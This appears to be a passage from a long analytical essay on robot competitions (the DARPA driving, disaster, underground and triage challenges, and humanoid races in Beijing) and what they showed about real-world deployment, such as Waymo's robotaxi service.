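DARPA concluded that the contest was largely "a software race", since every vehicle was mechanically able to finish. The vehicles did not have to find their own way, because teams received the route two hours before the start as a series of points, with a width and speed limit for each stretch. Carnegie Mellon's team used those two hours to plan its speeds in detail from maps and aerial images. During the race, each vehicle had to stay within the route's width limits and judge the ground ahead.

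Stanley did this with a colour camera, radar and five roof-mounted laser range finders. Each laser swept a line across the ground ahead, and the software combined these lines into a height map as the car moved. If two nearby points differed too much in height, the software marked the spot as an obstacle.

At first this produced many false alarms, because every bump tilted the lasers and made flat ground look like a wall. Stanford's team modelled how such errors grew in the fraction of a second between two measurements. To tune the model, they had a person drive the car across the desert. Any ground the person drove over must have been passable, so the software was wrong wherever it had marked that ground as an obstacle. This gave the team many correct answers without anyone labelling terrain by hand.

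The lasers could measure the ground only about 25 metres ahead, too short a distance for fast driving. The camera had a longer range but could not measure height. So the software learned the colours of the ground that the lasers had just found to be flat, and looked for similar colours further ahead. It kept updating these colours as the surface changed from gravel to dry lake bed. When the camera could not confirm a clear road, the car slowed down.

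Stanford's team also started testing early. It formed in July 2004, had a rough version of the whole system running in the desert by that December, and drove many hundreds of autonomous miles before the race. The 2004 event had helped every team by showing which failures to expect. It isn't possible to say how much each change contributed, and the two courses were different, but going from 5% to 100% of a course in 19 months was a real improvement. The teams could not have rehearsed the route, because DARPA had closed the area to them ten weeks before the race. But the conditions were controlled, with the robots starting five minutes apart and a control vehicle with a remote stop switch following each one.

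### Streets without pedestrians

The Urban Challenge added traffic. The vehicles had to obey California's traffic laws on the streets of a former air base in Victorville, alongside one another and several dozen cars with professional drivers. They had to take turns at four-way stops, merge, overtake, park and reroute around blocked roads. Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, won at an average of about 14 mph, ahead of entries from Stanford and Virginia Tech. Cars from MIT and Cornell collided at low speed, but both finished.

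The contest left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights. DARPA gave every team a digital map of the lanes and stop lines, the speed limit was 30 mph, and the weather was fine. These simplifications were sensible for a race with experimental robots, but they removed much of what makes city driving hard. A car at a four-way stop has to track a few large objects that follow known rules, but a pedestrian at a kerb may step out, wait or wave the car on, and the car has to predict which.

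Team DAD, from Morgan Hill, California, did only moderately well in 2005, covering 26 miles, but it built the invention that proved most useful in later driverless cars. This was a rotating unit of 64 lasers that scanned in every direction instead of only ahead. Its builder's company, Velodyne, turned the unit into a product, and five of the six finishers in 2007 used it, as did Google's first self-driving cars.

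### From the winning teams to Waymo

Google began its car project in January 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team. Thrun hired Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team, along with several of Stanford's programmers. They first aimed to drive ten 100-mile routes on California's public roads without a person taking over, and did so in 2010. In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone in one of the project's cars on public streets in Austin, Texas. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016.

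Waymo began carrying selected customers without a safety driver in 2019. In October 2020 it opened the service to the public in part of the Phoenix area, where streets are wide and rain is rare. October 2020 is the most useful date for the start of driverless taxis in the United States, because anyone in the area could then order a ride with no employee in the car. The company grew slowly after that. It announced its first million miles without a human driver more than two years after the public opening, and over that distance it counted two collisions that a human driver would have had to report to the police (Waymo, 2023).

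The table shows the time from each contest win to the later milestones. The ride counts for 2023 and 2025 come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

| Milestone | Date | Years after the 2005 win | Years after the 2007 win |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passenger rides alone on public streets | October 2015 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Driverless service opens to the public | October 2020 | 15.0 | 12.9 |
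| 10,000 rides a week | May 2023 | 17.6 | 15.5 |
| 250,000 rides a week | April 2025 | 19.5 | 17.4 |
| 400,000 rides a week | February 2026 | 20.3 | 18.3 |

"At scale" has no natural threshold. If it means 250,000 rides a week, driverless taxis reached it nineteen and a half years after the desert race, and more than three-quarters of that time passed before the service opened to the public.

Growth was hard to forecast even once the service worked. Weekly rides rose 25-fold in the two years to April 2025, and eWeek pointed out that the same rate would bring a million rides a week by early 2026. The actual figure in February 2026 was a little over 400,000.

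### The service in 2026

Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 US cities with Waymo service in October 2026, up from six metropolitan areas in February. The company gave 15 million rides in 2025. In February it planned to add more than 20 cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo, but it was well behind with two months left.

California publishes the most detailed figures. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses filings with the state's utilities regulator. They show that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than at the previous peak in April. Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months from the spring, and rides fell over the summer. From July to September, its cars drove nearly 48% of their miles in the state without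 a passenger.

The cars still request human help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Waymo says the agents answer questions from the car, which can reject their advice, and that nobody drives the cars remotely. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that seven companies, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. The Californian filings disclose some of this information. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter, about four for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles.

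If that rate also held in other states, Waymo's four million miles a week in February would have produced about 19,600 such stops. Shared among 70 agents around the clock, that is fewer than two an hour each. The estimate is rough, but it fits the company's description of occasional advice much better than it fits secret remote driving. Advice can still cause harm. Markey's office cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. (Tesla told the senator that its own remote staff can take control and drive a car at up to 10 mph.)

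Waymo publishes crash rates for the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver up to June 2026, and compares them with estimated rates for human drivers on similar streets.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

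Crashes that injured pedestrians, whom the Urban Challenge had excluded, were 93% below the benchmark. The smallest reduction was 48%, for front-to-rear crashes with injuries.

Waymo made these calculations itself, but it takes the crashes from mandatory federal reports and lists them so that others can check. It adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The least certain step is a correction for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which raises the human rate only in the injury-crash row. The serious-injury benchmark has no such correction, and the gap there is still the largest. Analysts have raised another limitation, which is that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

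Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. US traffic kills roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so average human driving would cause only about three deaths over Waymo's total distance. The evidence supports the claim that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do on the same kinds of street, but it is weak evidence of their safety in snow, on country roads or in cities the company has not mapped.

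The driverless taxi business is less proven than the driving technology. Alphabet's division for Waymo and several smaller ventures lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, according to Hong. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported that Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo had added about 1,000 vehicles in the previous eight months, or 125 a month, and would need to add more than 1,100 a month to meet that target. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, adds that the company wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would have meant doubling the fleet in ten weeks.

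### What the companies promised

Between 2012 and 2019, executives at several large companies gave dates for self-driving cars.

| Company | Promise | Outcome | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | In 2012, Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years | Public driverless service in one area in 2020 | 1.6 |
| Ford | In 2016, a car without a steering wheel or pedals, in high volume for ride-hailing by 2021 | Argo AI, the company developing its driving system, closed in 2022 | Cancelled |
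| General Motors | In 2017, a large-scale robotaxi service in dense cities in 2019 | Small service in San Francisco from 2022; GM stopped funding it in 2024 | Cancelled |
| Tesla | In 2019, Elon Musk said there would be more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | First small service in 2025, with an employee in each car | Above 7 |

Google's promise was the earliest of the four and came closest. The later promises were less accurate, even though the people who made them could see years of road tests. Musk's depended on software alone, since Tesla expected an update to turn cars that customers already owned into taxis. Stumpf calls Waymo the clear leader in the United States with about 4,000 cars, so a million taxis was still far off in 2026.

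General Motors' subsidiary, Cruise, put driverless taxis on the streets of San Francisco. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and a year later General Motors gave up on the business. General Motors' promise failed partly because of a rare event that no contest had covered and few test drives would include.

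### Did the contests mislead people?

One explanation for the missed dates is that the contests made the problem look almost solved. They did leave out the hardest parts of city driving, and they rewarded cars for finishing once. The five finishers of 2005 drove 660 miles between them without a failure that ended their run. A statistical rule of thumb, the "rule of three", gives the most that such a record can prove. After *n* miles without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*:

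3 ÷ 660 miles = 1 failure per 220 miles

Even this flatters the robots, because it ignores the 18 vehicles that did not finish. The human benchmark for crashes with serious injuries is 0.21 per million miles. To show with the same confidence that a car does better, its makers would need this distance without a single such crash:

3 ÷ 0.21 = 14.3 million miles

The contests could therefore show that autonomous driving was possible, but not how far it was from being safe. Measuring that takes more than 20,000 times the distance the five finishers drove, so anyone who thought the wins meant that little work remained badly underestimated how much evidence was still to be collected.

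DARPA did not make that mistake at the time. In its report on the 2005 race, it warned that a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments, cities in particular, "remains a challenge". DARPA wrote only later that the contests had created a community that would make fleets of autonomous cars "a near certainty" a decade on. The timing of the promises does not fit this explanation either. Companies made the boldest ones ten years or more after the last contest, when they had far better evidence from their own cars. Contest experience also does not distinguish the company that succeeded from those that failed, since both had contest veterans. One of Argo's founders had worked on Carnegie Mellon's winning car, and a founder of Cruise had been on MIT's team for the 2004 race. Some outsiders were more cautious, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who published much later dates in 2018.

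The other explanation is that a product that can kill people normally takes 15 to 20 years to reach the public. The airbag fits this pattern. John Hetrick patented one in 1953, General Motors first sold cars with airbags to the public in 1973, and US law required them in all new cars only in the late 1990s. But it is easy to pick an example with the right dates, as RoboCup's founders did with aeroplanes and the Moon landing.

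The rarity of crashes supports this explanation better than any single precedent, because it takes many miles of driving to show that a car is safe. Waymo had driven about 20 million test miles on public roads by early 2020, nearly all with a safety driver, and opened its public service that October. A small fleet needs years to drive that far. But Waymo was also still developing the cars during those years. It rebuilt its sensors and software several times, and in 2026 it was still having trouble with freeways. Much of the 15 years went to research that the contests had not shown to be necessary.

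Fifteen years is also how long Waymo, the front-runner, took. Ford and General Motors gave up, and a forecaster in 2007 could not have known which company would last, or whether any would have a parent company willing to lose billions of dollars a year. The median time across all serious attempts would be longer than Waymo's, and it would be undefined if more than half of them end in cancellation.

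## DARPA's disaster and underground contests

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Tech Wire Asia's *Disaster-response robot nets SKorean team $2m prize* reports that hydrogen built up as the fuel overheated, and workers could not vent it without exposing themselves to excess radiation. Explosions then wrecked three reactor buildings. According to Kohlbrecher's *DRC post mortem* (2016), a talk by a member of a competing team, the idea for DARPA's next big robot contest came from a close study of the accident's first 24 hours, when someone able to reach the right valves might still have limited the damage.

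DARPA announced the Robotics Challenge in 2012. In the first round of physical trials, in December 2013, teams attempted each task separately, and the top scorer, the Japanese company Schaft, earned 27 points out of 32. Vision Systems Design's *Google's Schaft humanoid robot wins DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that DARPA expected the robots to have roughly the competence of a two-year-old child by the finals. People would still choose the tasks, but a robot told to "Close the valve" would do so by itself.

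### Eight tasks in an hour

The finals took place in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015, with 23 teams. The official account, *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Krotkov, Hackett and colleagues, 2017), details eight tasks:

1. Drive a utility vehicle to the site.
2. Get out of it.
3. Open a door and go through.
4. Find and open a valve.
5. Cut a hole in a wall with a power tool.
6. Do a surprise task, which on the second day meant moving a plug from one socket to another.
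7. Cross rubble or clear a way through debris.
8. Climb a flight of stairs.

Each task was worth one point. Every team had two runs of up to an hour each, on separate days, and only the better one counted. Time broke ties. Scientific American lists KAIST, a South Korean university, as the winner.

| Team | Points | Time (min:s) | How the robot moved on flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | 8 | 44:28 | Wheels at the knees and ankles |
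| IHMC Robotics | 8 | 50:26 | Two legs |
| Tartan Rescue | 8 | 55:15 | Tracks on its arms and legs |
| NimbRo Rescue | 7 | 34:00 | Four legs ending in wheels |
| RoboSimian | 7 | 47:59 | Four limbs, with wheels |
| MIT | 7 | 50:25 | Two legs |
| WPI-CMU | 7 | 56:06 | Two legs |

Only the top three completed every task, and none of them managed it on both days.

People disagreed about how hard the course was. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* compares the finals with the tasks DARPA first proposed and finds that only one of the eight remained intact. For example, the robots did not have to climb into the vehicle, and nearly all the vehicles had modifications that helped the robots drive or get out. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* compares the finals with the 2013 trials and finds a big increase in difficulty, though ten teams still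 each earned more than half the points. Both are right, because the finals were harder than anything these robots had done before but easier than the emergency that inspired them.

The operators sat in a garage out of sight of the course. DARPA deliberately degraded their radio link, which The Robot Report describes as a way to see how people and robots would work together in a disaster like Fukushima. The operators always had a slow connection of about 9,600 bits a second, enough for a page of text about every two seconds. A much faster connection, for images, cut out for up to 30 seconds at a time while the robot was indoors, so a team that steered every movement by video would have spent much of its hour waiting.

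The way around this was supervised autonomy, in which the robot carries out a short stretch of work, such as a few steps or a grasp, and a person checks the result and chooses what comes next. Teams differed in how much they left to the robot. WRVO (2015), a public radio station, describes people pushing buttons to trigger every move. IHMC, a research institute in Florida, now says its second-placed robot worked "under scrupulous direct teleoperation". DARPA had expected robots that would obey a spoken order, so it was wrong about at least one of the top three teams.

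### Why the robots fell

Videos of falling robots became the best-known result of the contest. A wheeled robot can stop and wait if it loses contact with its operator, but a two-legged robot halfway through a step has to finish it, and if its plan is wrong, stopping will not prevent a fall. Small errors by a person or a program could therefore end a run. WRVO's reporter watched one team's robot drive, open the door and turn the valve over more than 40 minutes, and then fall over.

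In their own studies, the teams attributed failures to people as well as machines. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), by the team that came fourth, cites reports collected from the competitors showing that operator mistakes caused failures for many of them. The team's own second run went wrong when an operator triggered the wrong motion, which the software did nothing to prevent. The robot then caught on a piece of debris. Nobody had practised for this, and the robot's motors overheated during the long effort to free it.

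WPI-CMU, a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, planned for such mistakes. *No Falls, No Resets* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues) describes a controller that monitored the robot for signs of impending failure, stopped the motion and let the supervisor fix the problem remotely. According to ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, WPI-CMU was the only team to attempt all the tasks without a fall or physical help from people. It scored 14 of 16 possible points over the two days, missing the wall-cutting point twice, once because of a program design error and once because an arm failed.

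WPI-CMU still finished seventh, partly because the rules counted only the better of each team's two runs and did not reward consistency. A robot that completed the course half the time had a 75% chance of doing so at least once, which gave teams good reason to build a fast robot even if it sometimes fell.

*Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) linked better performance to a good division of work between operator and robot, and to displays that combined data from several sensors and showed more than one point of view. This is only a correlation among a few teams, and those with the best interfaces may also have had the best robots. But it agrees with what the teams reported, and more autonomy would not have helped a robot whose operator could not tell what it was about to do.

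### The winner's wheels

KAIST scored only 8 points in the 2013 trials, but for the finals it had a robot that could kneel and roll. Gizmag explains that when DRC-Hubo knelt, its lower legs became a stable platform, with wheels at the knees and ankles. Kneeling lowered the robot's center of gravity and widened its base, so it did not have to balance while it turned a valve or held a drill. It stood up when it needed to walk, as on the stairs.

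The rest of the table supports the same design choice. Four of the top five robots had wheels or tracks for level ground. NimbRo's robot was more than ten minutes faster than the winner over seven tasks, but it did not climb the stairs. KAIST's robot had both legs and wheels, so it was faster and less risky than a robot with only legs and could finish the course, which a robot with only wheels could not.

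Whether a contest design is a trick depends on whether the feature it exploits also exists outside the contest. In one sense the team did design the wheels for the test, because it knew that most of the course would be flat. But most floors in a power station are flat too, so the wheels would be useful in many of the places DARPA had in mind. The modified vehicles are a clearer case of fitting the test, since nobody can count on finding one outside a damaged reactor.

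Legs remained a weakness for some years. The Avatar XPRIZE was a later contest for remotely operated robots. *Team Northeastern's Approach to ANA XPRIZE Avatar Final Testing* (2023) reports that the only humanoids that did not fall in the final had wheels instead of legs.

### Searching tunnels with one supervisor

In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge (2018–2021), teams used robots to search mines, tunnels, caves and underground buildings for objects such as backpacks, mobile phones and heated mannequins that stood in for survivors. According to *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022), a team could send in any number of robots of any size, but no people, and only one person could command them and see their data. Rock blocks radio signals, so the robots often had to explore out of contact.

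The final took place in September 2021 on a course the teams had not seen, in a former limestone mine in Louisville, Kentucky. The course contained 40 objects. To score a point, a team had to report an object's type correctly and give its location to within five metres. Each team had an hour and only 45 reports, which left little room for false alarms.

Team CERBERUS, led from Norway, Switzerland and the United States, and a team from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, each found 23 of the 40 objects, and CERBERUS won the tie-break. MARBLE, from Colorado, came third with 18, and the other five finalists found 17, 13, 7, 2 and 2.

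Each robot built a map from its sensors, chose where to go next, and sent back pictures of likely objects when it had a connection. The supervisor sent robots to promising areas, dealt with those in trouble, and decided which objects to report. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes how the team put this work on a single computer with two main programs, one for directing the robots and one for maps and detected objects. In earlier rounds, its supervisor had switched between several computers.

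The human operator still contributed a good deal. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023), MARBLE's account of the final, records only five manual interventions, but the operator also scored seven of the team's 18 points by identifying objects in the robots' live camera images. Without those seven points, and with nothing else changed, MARBLE would have come fifth with 11. The team found radio conditions better than it had expected, and worse reception would have given the operator fewer chances to score this way.

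*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) compares robots with and without an operator across 16 missions, under rules adapted from the challenge. With an operator, the robots found more objects and went longer between safety problems. In routine conditions they did about as well alone, and the comparison suggests that operators helped mainly in awkward places. One operator said that an operator would have intervened when a robot dog "did get into a situation that it shouldn't have".

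CERBERUS had also needed this kind of help. *CERBERUS* (2022) describes the earlier rounds, in which the team came sixth of eleven and then fifth of ten. During one run, a software bug kept sending a robot home. After 54 minutes, the supervisor gave up on autonomous exploration and steered by setting points on the map. The rankings from either round would have been a poor guide to the final.

### Finding the injured

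DARPA's latest contest of this kind is the Triage Challenge. Triage means sorting casualties by how urgently they need care. Drones and ground robots have to find injured people, played by actors and mannequins, and assess them from a distance with cameras and other sensors. The aim is "scalable, timely, and accurate triage" when there are many casualties at once (Pamplin, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge*).

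The scoring for the 2025 event, set out in DARPA's *Systems Competition*, was generous to guesses. A robot earned 5 points for placing a casualty correctly. It earned another 4 for correctly reporting whether the person had severe bleeding and lost 2 for a wrong answer, with the same terms for trouble breathing. A coin toss on either question therefore gained a point on average:

(4 − 2) ÷ 2 = 1

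On these three items, a robot that found someone and then guessed would average 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points out of 13. A high total could therefore reflect good searching more than good diagnosis. DARPA guarded against this by requiring prizewinners to pass separate thresholds for location and for triage accuracy.

The final ran from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. DARPA's *Systems Competition* page describes separate tests of finding casualties, assessing them quickly, identifying injuries and measuring vital signs. Teams whose machines passed these tests with full autonomy went on to work alongside human medics. The machines found casualties and advised on whom to evacuate first, while the medics treated them. A team earned a 15-point bonus if its machines ran autonomously for at least 60% of the scenario.

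RoboScout, from the University of Maryland, won the DARPA Triage Challenge's $1.5 million grand prize with custom-built drones and three of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots. It had come third in 2024 and second in 2025. Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, describes the scenario as the aftermath of a tornado at an open-air market, with 54 casualties. Some were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, some were slumped in cars, and others were walking around asking for help.

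Most of the eight tasks at DARPA's 2015 contest in Pomona required a robot to handle something, but the two later contests mainly required robots to observe. Moving around also became much easier for robots after 2015, and DARPA said it expected widely available outdoor robots to cope with the terrain at the 2025 event. The three contests therefore show clear progress in locomotion and perception, but they provide almost no evidence about manipulation after 2015.

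### Robots in real disasters

Before the 2015 finals, DARPA predicted that the resulting technologies would "transform the field of robotics" and speed up the development of robots that could carry out whole tasks in dangerous places. When the finals ended, it called them the beginning of a future in which robots would work alongside people in disasters (Control Design, *Republic of Korea, U.S. take top spots at DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, 2015). DARPA gave no date for that future, so the prediction has no overrun ratio.

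Fukushima itself has relied on more specialised machines. Remote-controlled tracked robots entered the reactor buildings in April 2011, before the challenge existed. In November 2024 the plant's owner, TEPCO, recovered its first sample of melted fuel, weighing about 0.7 grams, with a remotely operated telescopic device that reached in through a pipe too narrow for a humanoid. It recovered a second sample, of about 0.2 grams, in April 2025. The reactors contain an estimated 880 tonnes of melted fuel, and in July 2025 TEPCO postponed full-scale removal to 2037 or later. DARPA had a different job in mind for its robots, which was to step in during the first day of an accident. No comparable nuclear accident has happened since, so nobody has directly tested whether robots could do that.

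Ordinary emergency services seem to be turning to remotely controlled robots and aerial pictures. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security was still assessing a Spot-based robot with first responders in El Paso, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026). The robot carries cameras and an arm, and a person drives it from a safe distance. Software that interprets drone images seems to have spread further. Texas A&M (2026) reports that users from 63 agencies have trained on its program CLARKE, which grades the damage to each building after a disaster. These users may not all use CLARKE routinely, and it leaves all the physical work to people.

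Laboratory robots have improved far more than these examples suggest. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes IHMC's newest humanoid, which goes through doors and sorts objects at several stations automatically, in tens of seconds. In 2015, the institute's operators needed most of an hour for eight tasks. However, IHMC chose the new tasks and ran them in its own setting. Humanoids that now do paid work are mainly in factories and warehouses, where staff can clear the floor and call an engineer.

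### What a win can prove

A prize contest tests whether a robot's sensors, software, motors, radio and operators can work together on a date the organizers choose, which is much harder than demonstrating each part separately in a laboratory. KAIST's robot completed the course, which proved that such a system was possible under rules its builders had read in advance.

The contest provided very little evidence about reliability. KAIST completed the course in one of its two runs, so its robot's true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 97% (a 90% confidence interval). By the rule of three, a team would need about 60 successful runs in a row to show with 95% confidence that its robot fails less than 5% of the time.

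Buyers most need to know about the failures and delays that repeated tests reveal and a single good run on video would hide. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) reports 33 timed runs of bomb-disposal tasks with a humanoid that NASA had first built for the Robotics Challenge. The robot succeeded in 19 runs (58%) and fell in ten. Even in the best cases, it spent half the time waiting for its operator. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022), on a field exercise with Germany's nuclear emergency service, names robustness and reliability as users' main priority. They want robots that start on request and run around the clock.

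Cost was not part of the score either. In 2015 DARPA supplied humanoid robots to several teams, including IHMC and MIT, and engineers could repair and adjust them overnight. A fire brigade would have to pay for the robot, the spare parts and the engineers.

Contests can give some evidence of transfer, meaning success in places or tasks new to the robot, if the organisers vary the conditions. The Subterranean final did this by hiding the course. The 2025 Triage Challenge went further by scoring the same teams on two different courses, a crashed transport plane and a night ambush. According to DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*, DART won the plane course with 536 points, ahead of RoboScout's 383, but came fourth on the night course. UAS-DTU, from Delhi, came sixth on the plane course and second on the night course, one point behind the winner.

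## Robots against human athletes

Organisers of robot races cannot adjust human athletic records, whereas DARPA could make its tasks easier or harder from one contest to the next. In 2026, robots beat several human records. On 19 April, a humanoid called Lightning, built by the Chinese phone maker Honor, ran a half marathon through E-Town, a technology district of Beijing, in 50 minutes 26 seconds. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) gives the human record as 57:20, which Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set in Lisbon the month before. A year earlier, the robot Tiangong Ultra had won the first race of this kind in 2:40:42.

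### Two half marathons in Beijing

The course was 21.0975 km long, so Lightning's average speed was:

21,097.5 m ÷ 3,026 s = 6.97 m/s

That is 11:57 for every 5 km, a race distance that expert surveys have used as a milestone. Kiplimo averaged 6.13 m/s and Tiangong Ultra 2.19 m/s, a gentle jog. The robots' winning time fell by a factor of 3.2 in a year. Lightning ran more than twice as fast as RoboCup's draft roadmap requires for a full-size football pitch.

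Most of the other robots did not finish. In 2025, six of 20 teams finished. *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids* (Liu and Hu, 2026) reports about 300 robots from more than 100 teams in 2026, with a completion rate of just over 45%.

The large improvement between the two races came despite stricter rules on human help. In 2025 teams could change batteries at supply stations and could send in a replacement robot for a time penalty, according to CGTN's *New rules defined for world's 1st humanoid robot half-marathon* (2025), so one finishing time could belong to several robots. Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) describes how, in 2026, a judge in a golf cart followed each robot and recorded battery changes, violations and penalties. Powrie (2026), in *How AI is transforming human robots*, adds that teams now lost time if they took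 a robot off the course to change its batteries. Staff could no longer follow on foot, and Li (2026) reports that autonomous robots could receive human help in only four situations.

Only 38% of the 2026 entries ran autonomously, according to Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026). People steered the rest by remote control. To encourage autonomy, the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026) reports that a second Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48:19, under remote control. Its adjusted time was:

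48:19 × 1.2 = 57:59

The adjustment put the steered robot behind three autonomous Honor robots and Kiplimo. Before the adjustment, the autonomous winner was only about 4% slower than the steered robot, so a human pilot gave little advantage on this course, at least to Honor.

One reason is that the course required little judgement from the robots. Barriers or strips of greenery separated them from about 12,000 human runners, and they started 30 seconds apart. The organisers offered to help each team map the route (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025), and teams rehearsed the full distance at night before the race. Teams in DARPA's 2005 desert race could not practise on their route. Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that the Beijing robots met the definition of autonomy for this task, but compared them to early self-driving cars that could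 only follow a lane.

Lightning crashed into a railing just metres from the finish, and people had to help it up, according to The Standard's *Humanoid robots race past humans in Beijing half marathon showing rapid advances* (2026). Despite the delay, the winner beat the human record by almost seven minutes. The Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) instead describes a late fall by the remote-controlled robot.

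### Longer legs and cooler motors

Running for 50 minutes is hard for a robot partly because its motors heat up. A motor's heat rises with roughly the square of its torque, and running demands high torque at every step. *This robot can do more push-ups because it sweats* (Kirkpatrick, 2016) described heat as a regular constraint on humanoids. Honor adapted liquid cooling from its phones and pumped more than four litres a minute through the system. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that motors had long been good enough for short runs, but cooling was the bottleneck over longer distances.

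Lightning's build also suited the task. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* gives its height as 169 cm and its leg length as 95 cm. Long legs cover more ground with each stride but are harder to swing, because a weight's resistance to swinging grows with the square of its distance from the hip. A kilogram 90 cm below the hip resists nine times as much as one 30 cm below it. Ding points out that the fastest robots had huge motors at the hips and knees, small arms, and very light shins and feet. Light feet also waste less energy when they hit the ground.

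The robots probably learned to run through reinforcement learning in simulation, as RoboCup's football robots do. This method was already in use in 2021, when Cassie, a two-legged robot from Oregon State, ran 5 km outdoors with a learned gait. Fern, who helped build Cassie, sees no scientific advance in the Beijing result and credits "good old-fashioned engineering and investment".

Li's account of another entrant fits that explanation. Zhishen Technology, a company little more than two years old, developed its runner in just over two months. It took all 12 joint motors from a four-legged robot it already mass-produced, and adapted the controller from its four-legged robots too. RoboCup teams had also benefited from factory-made hardware.

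### The World Humanoid Robot Games

In August 2026 Beijing held the second World Humanoid Robot Games, a multi-sport event for robots, in its speed-skating hall. The event drew 2,056 robots from 666 teams, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026). The table compares the best results with those of the first Games. The running times come from Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026), and the earlier sprint and jump results come from China Services Info's *Multiple machines beat human records at second World Humanoid Robot Games*.

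| Event | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26 |
| High jump | 0.95 m | 2.88 m, standing | 2.45 m, with a run-up |

The jump comparison is unfair because the human record comes from a different event with different mechanics. The running times are more comparable, although the fastest robots all competed in the class for large machines. The fastest small robot ran 100 m in 11.98 seconds, well behind Usain Bolt's record.

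Robots lost much less speed than people do as the distance grew. The winning robot in the 100 m averaged 11.6 m/s and the winner in the 1,500 m averaged 10.6 m/s, a drop of about 8%. The human record speed drops by about 30% between the same distances, because people tire. A robot's lead is therefore likely to grow with distance until heat or battery capacity limits the robot, so a single record is a poor measure of that lead.

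A forecaster who relied on past sprint times would have been badly wrong. The record for a two-legged robot over 100 m was 24.73 seconds in 2022, and the winner in 2025 was only 13% faster. If times had continued to fall by 13% every three years, a robot would have matched Bolt in about 2042 rather than in 2026. Two results are too few for a reliable trend, but few forecasters would have had much more data.

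Several of the robot sprinters, including the champion, ran into a padded barrier after the finish line. Some gave off sparks, staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers, and helpers carried almost all the robots away on stretchers, according to the Associated Press's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). The rules timed only the 100 metres, so a robot that could not stop was at no disadvantage.

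Builders had also removed many of the parts that a general-purpose robot needs. Scott Walter, an analyst at a robotics investment fund, told Live Science that the winners had fewer joints in their shoulders, hips and ankles, and no wrists or hands. This made them lighter and faster, but without hands to hold a baton, they could not have run the sprint relay.

### Table tennis against professionals

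Table tennis adds an opponent who is trying to make the robot miss. Researchers have worked on it since 1983, when the University of Portsmouth drew up rules for robot matches on a table 2 metres long and half a metre wide. *Application of Table Tennis Ball Trajectory and Rotation-Oriented Prediction Algorithm* describes a Bell Labs robot that managed rallies of nearly 20 shots with a person in 1987. Google DeepMind's robot, described in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024), played competitive matches. But according to Sony AI (2026), no robot had surpassed amateur level in competitive play before its own, Ace.

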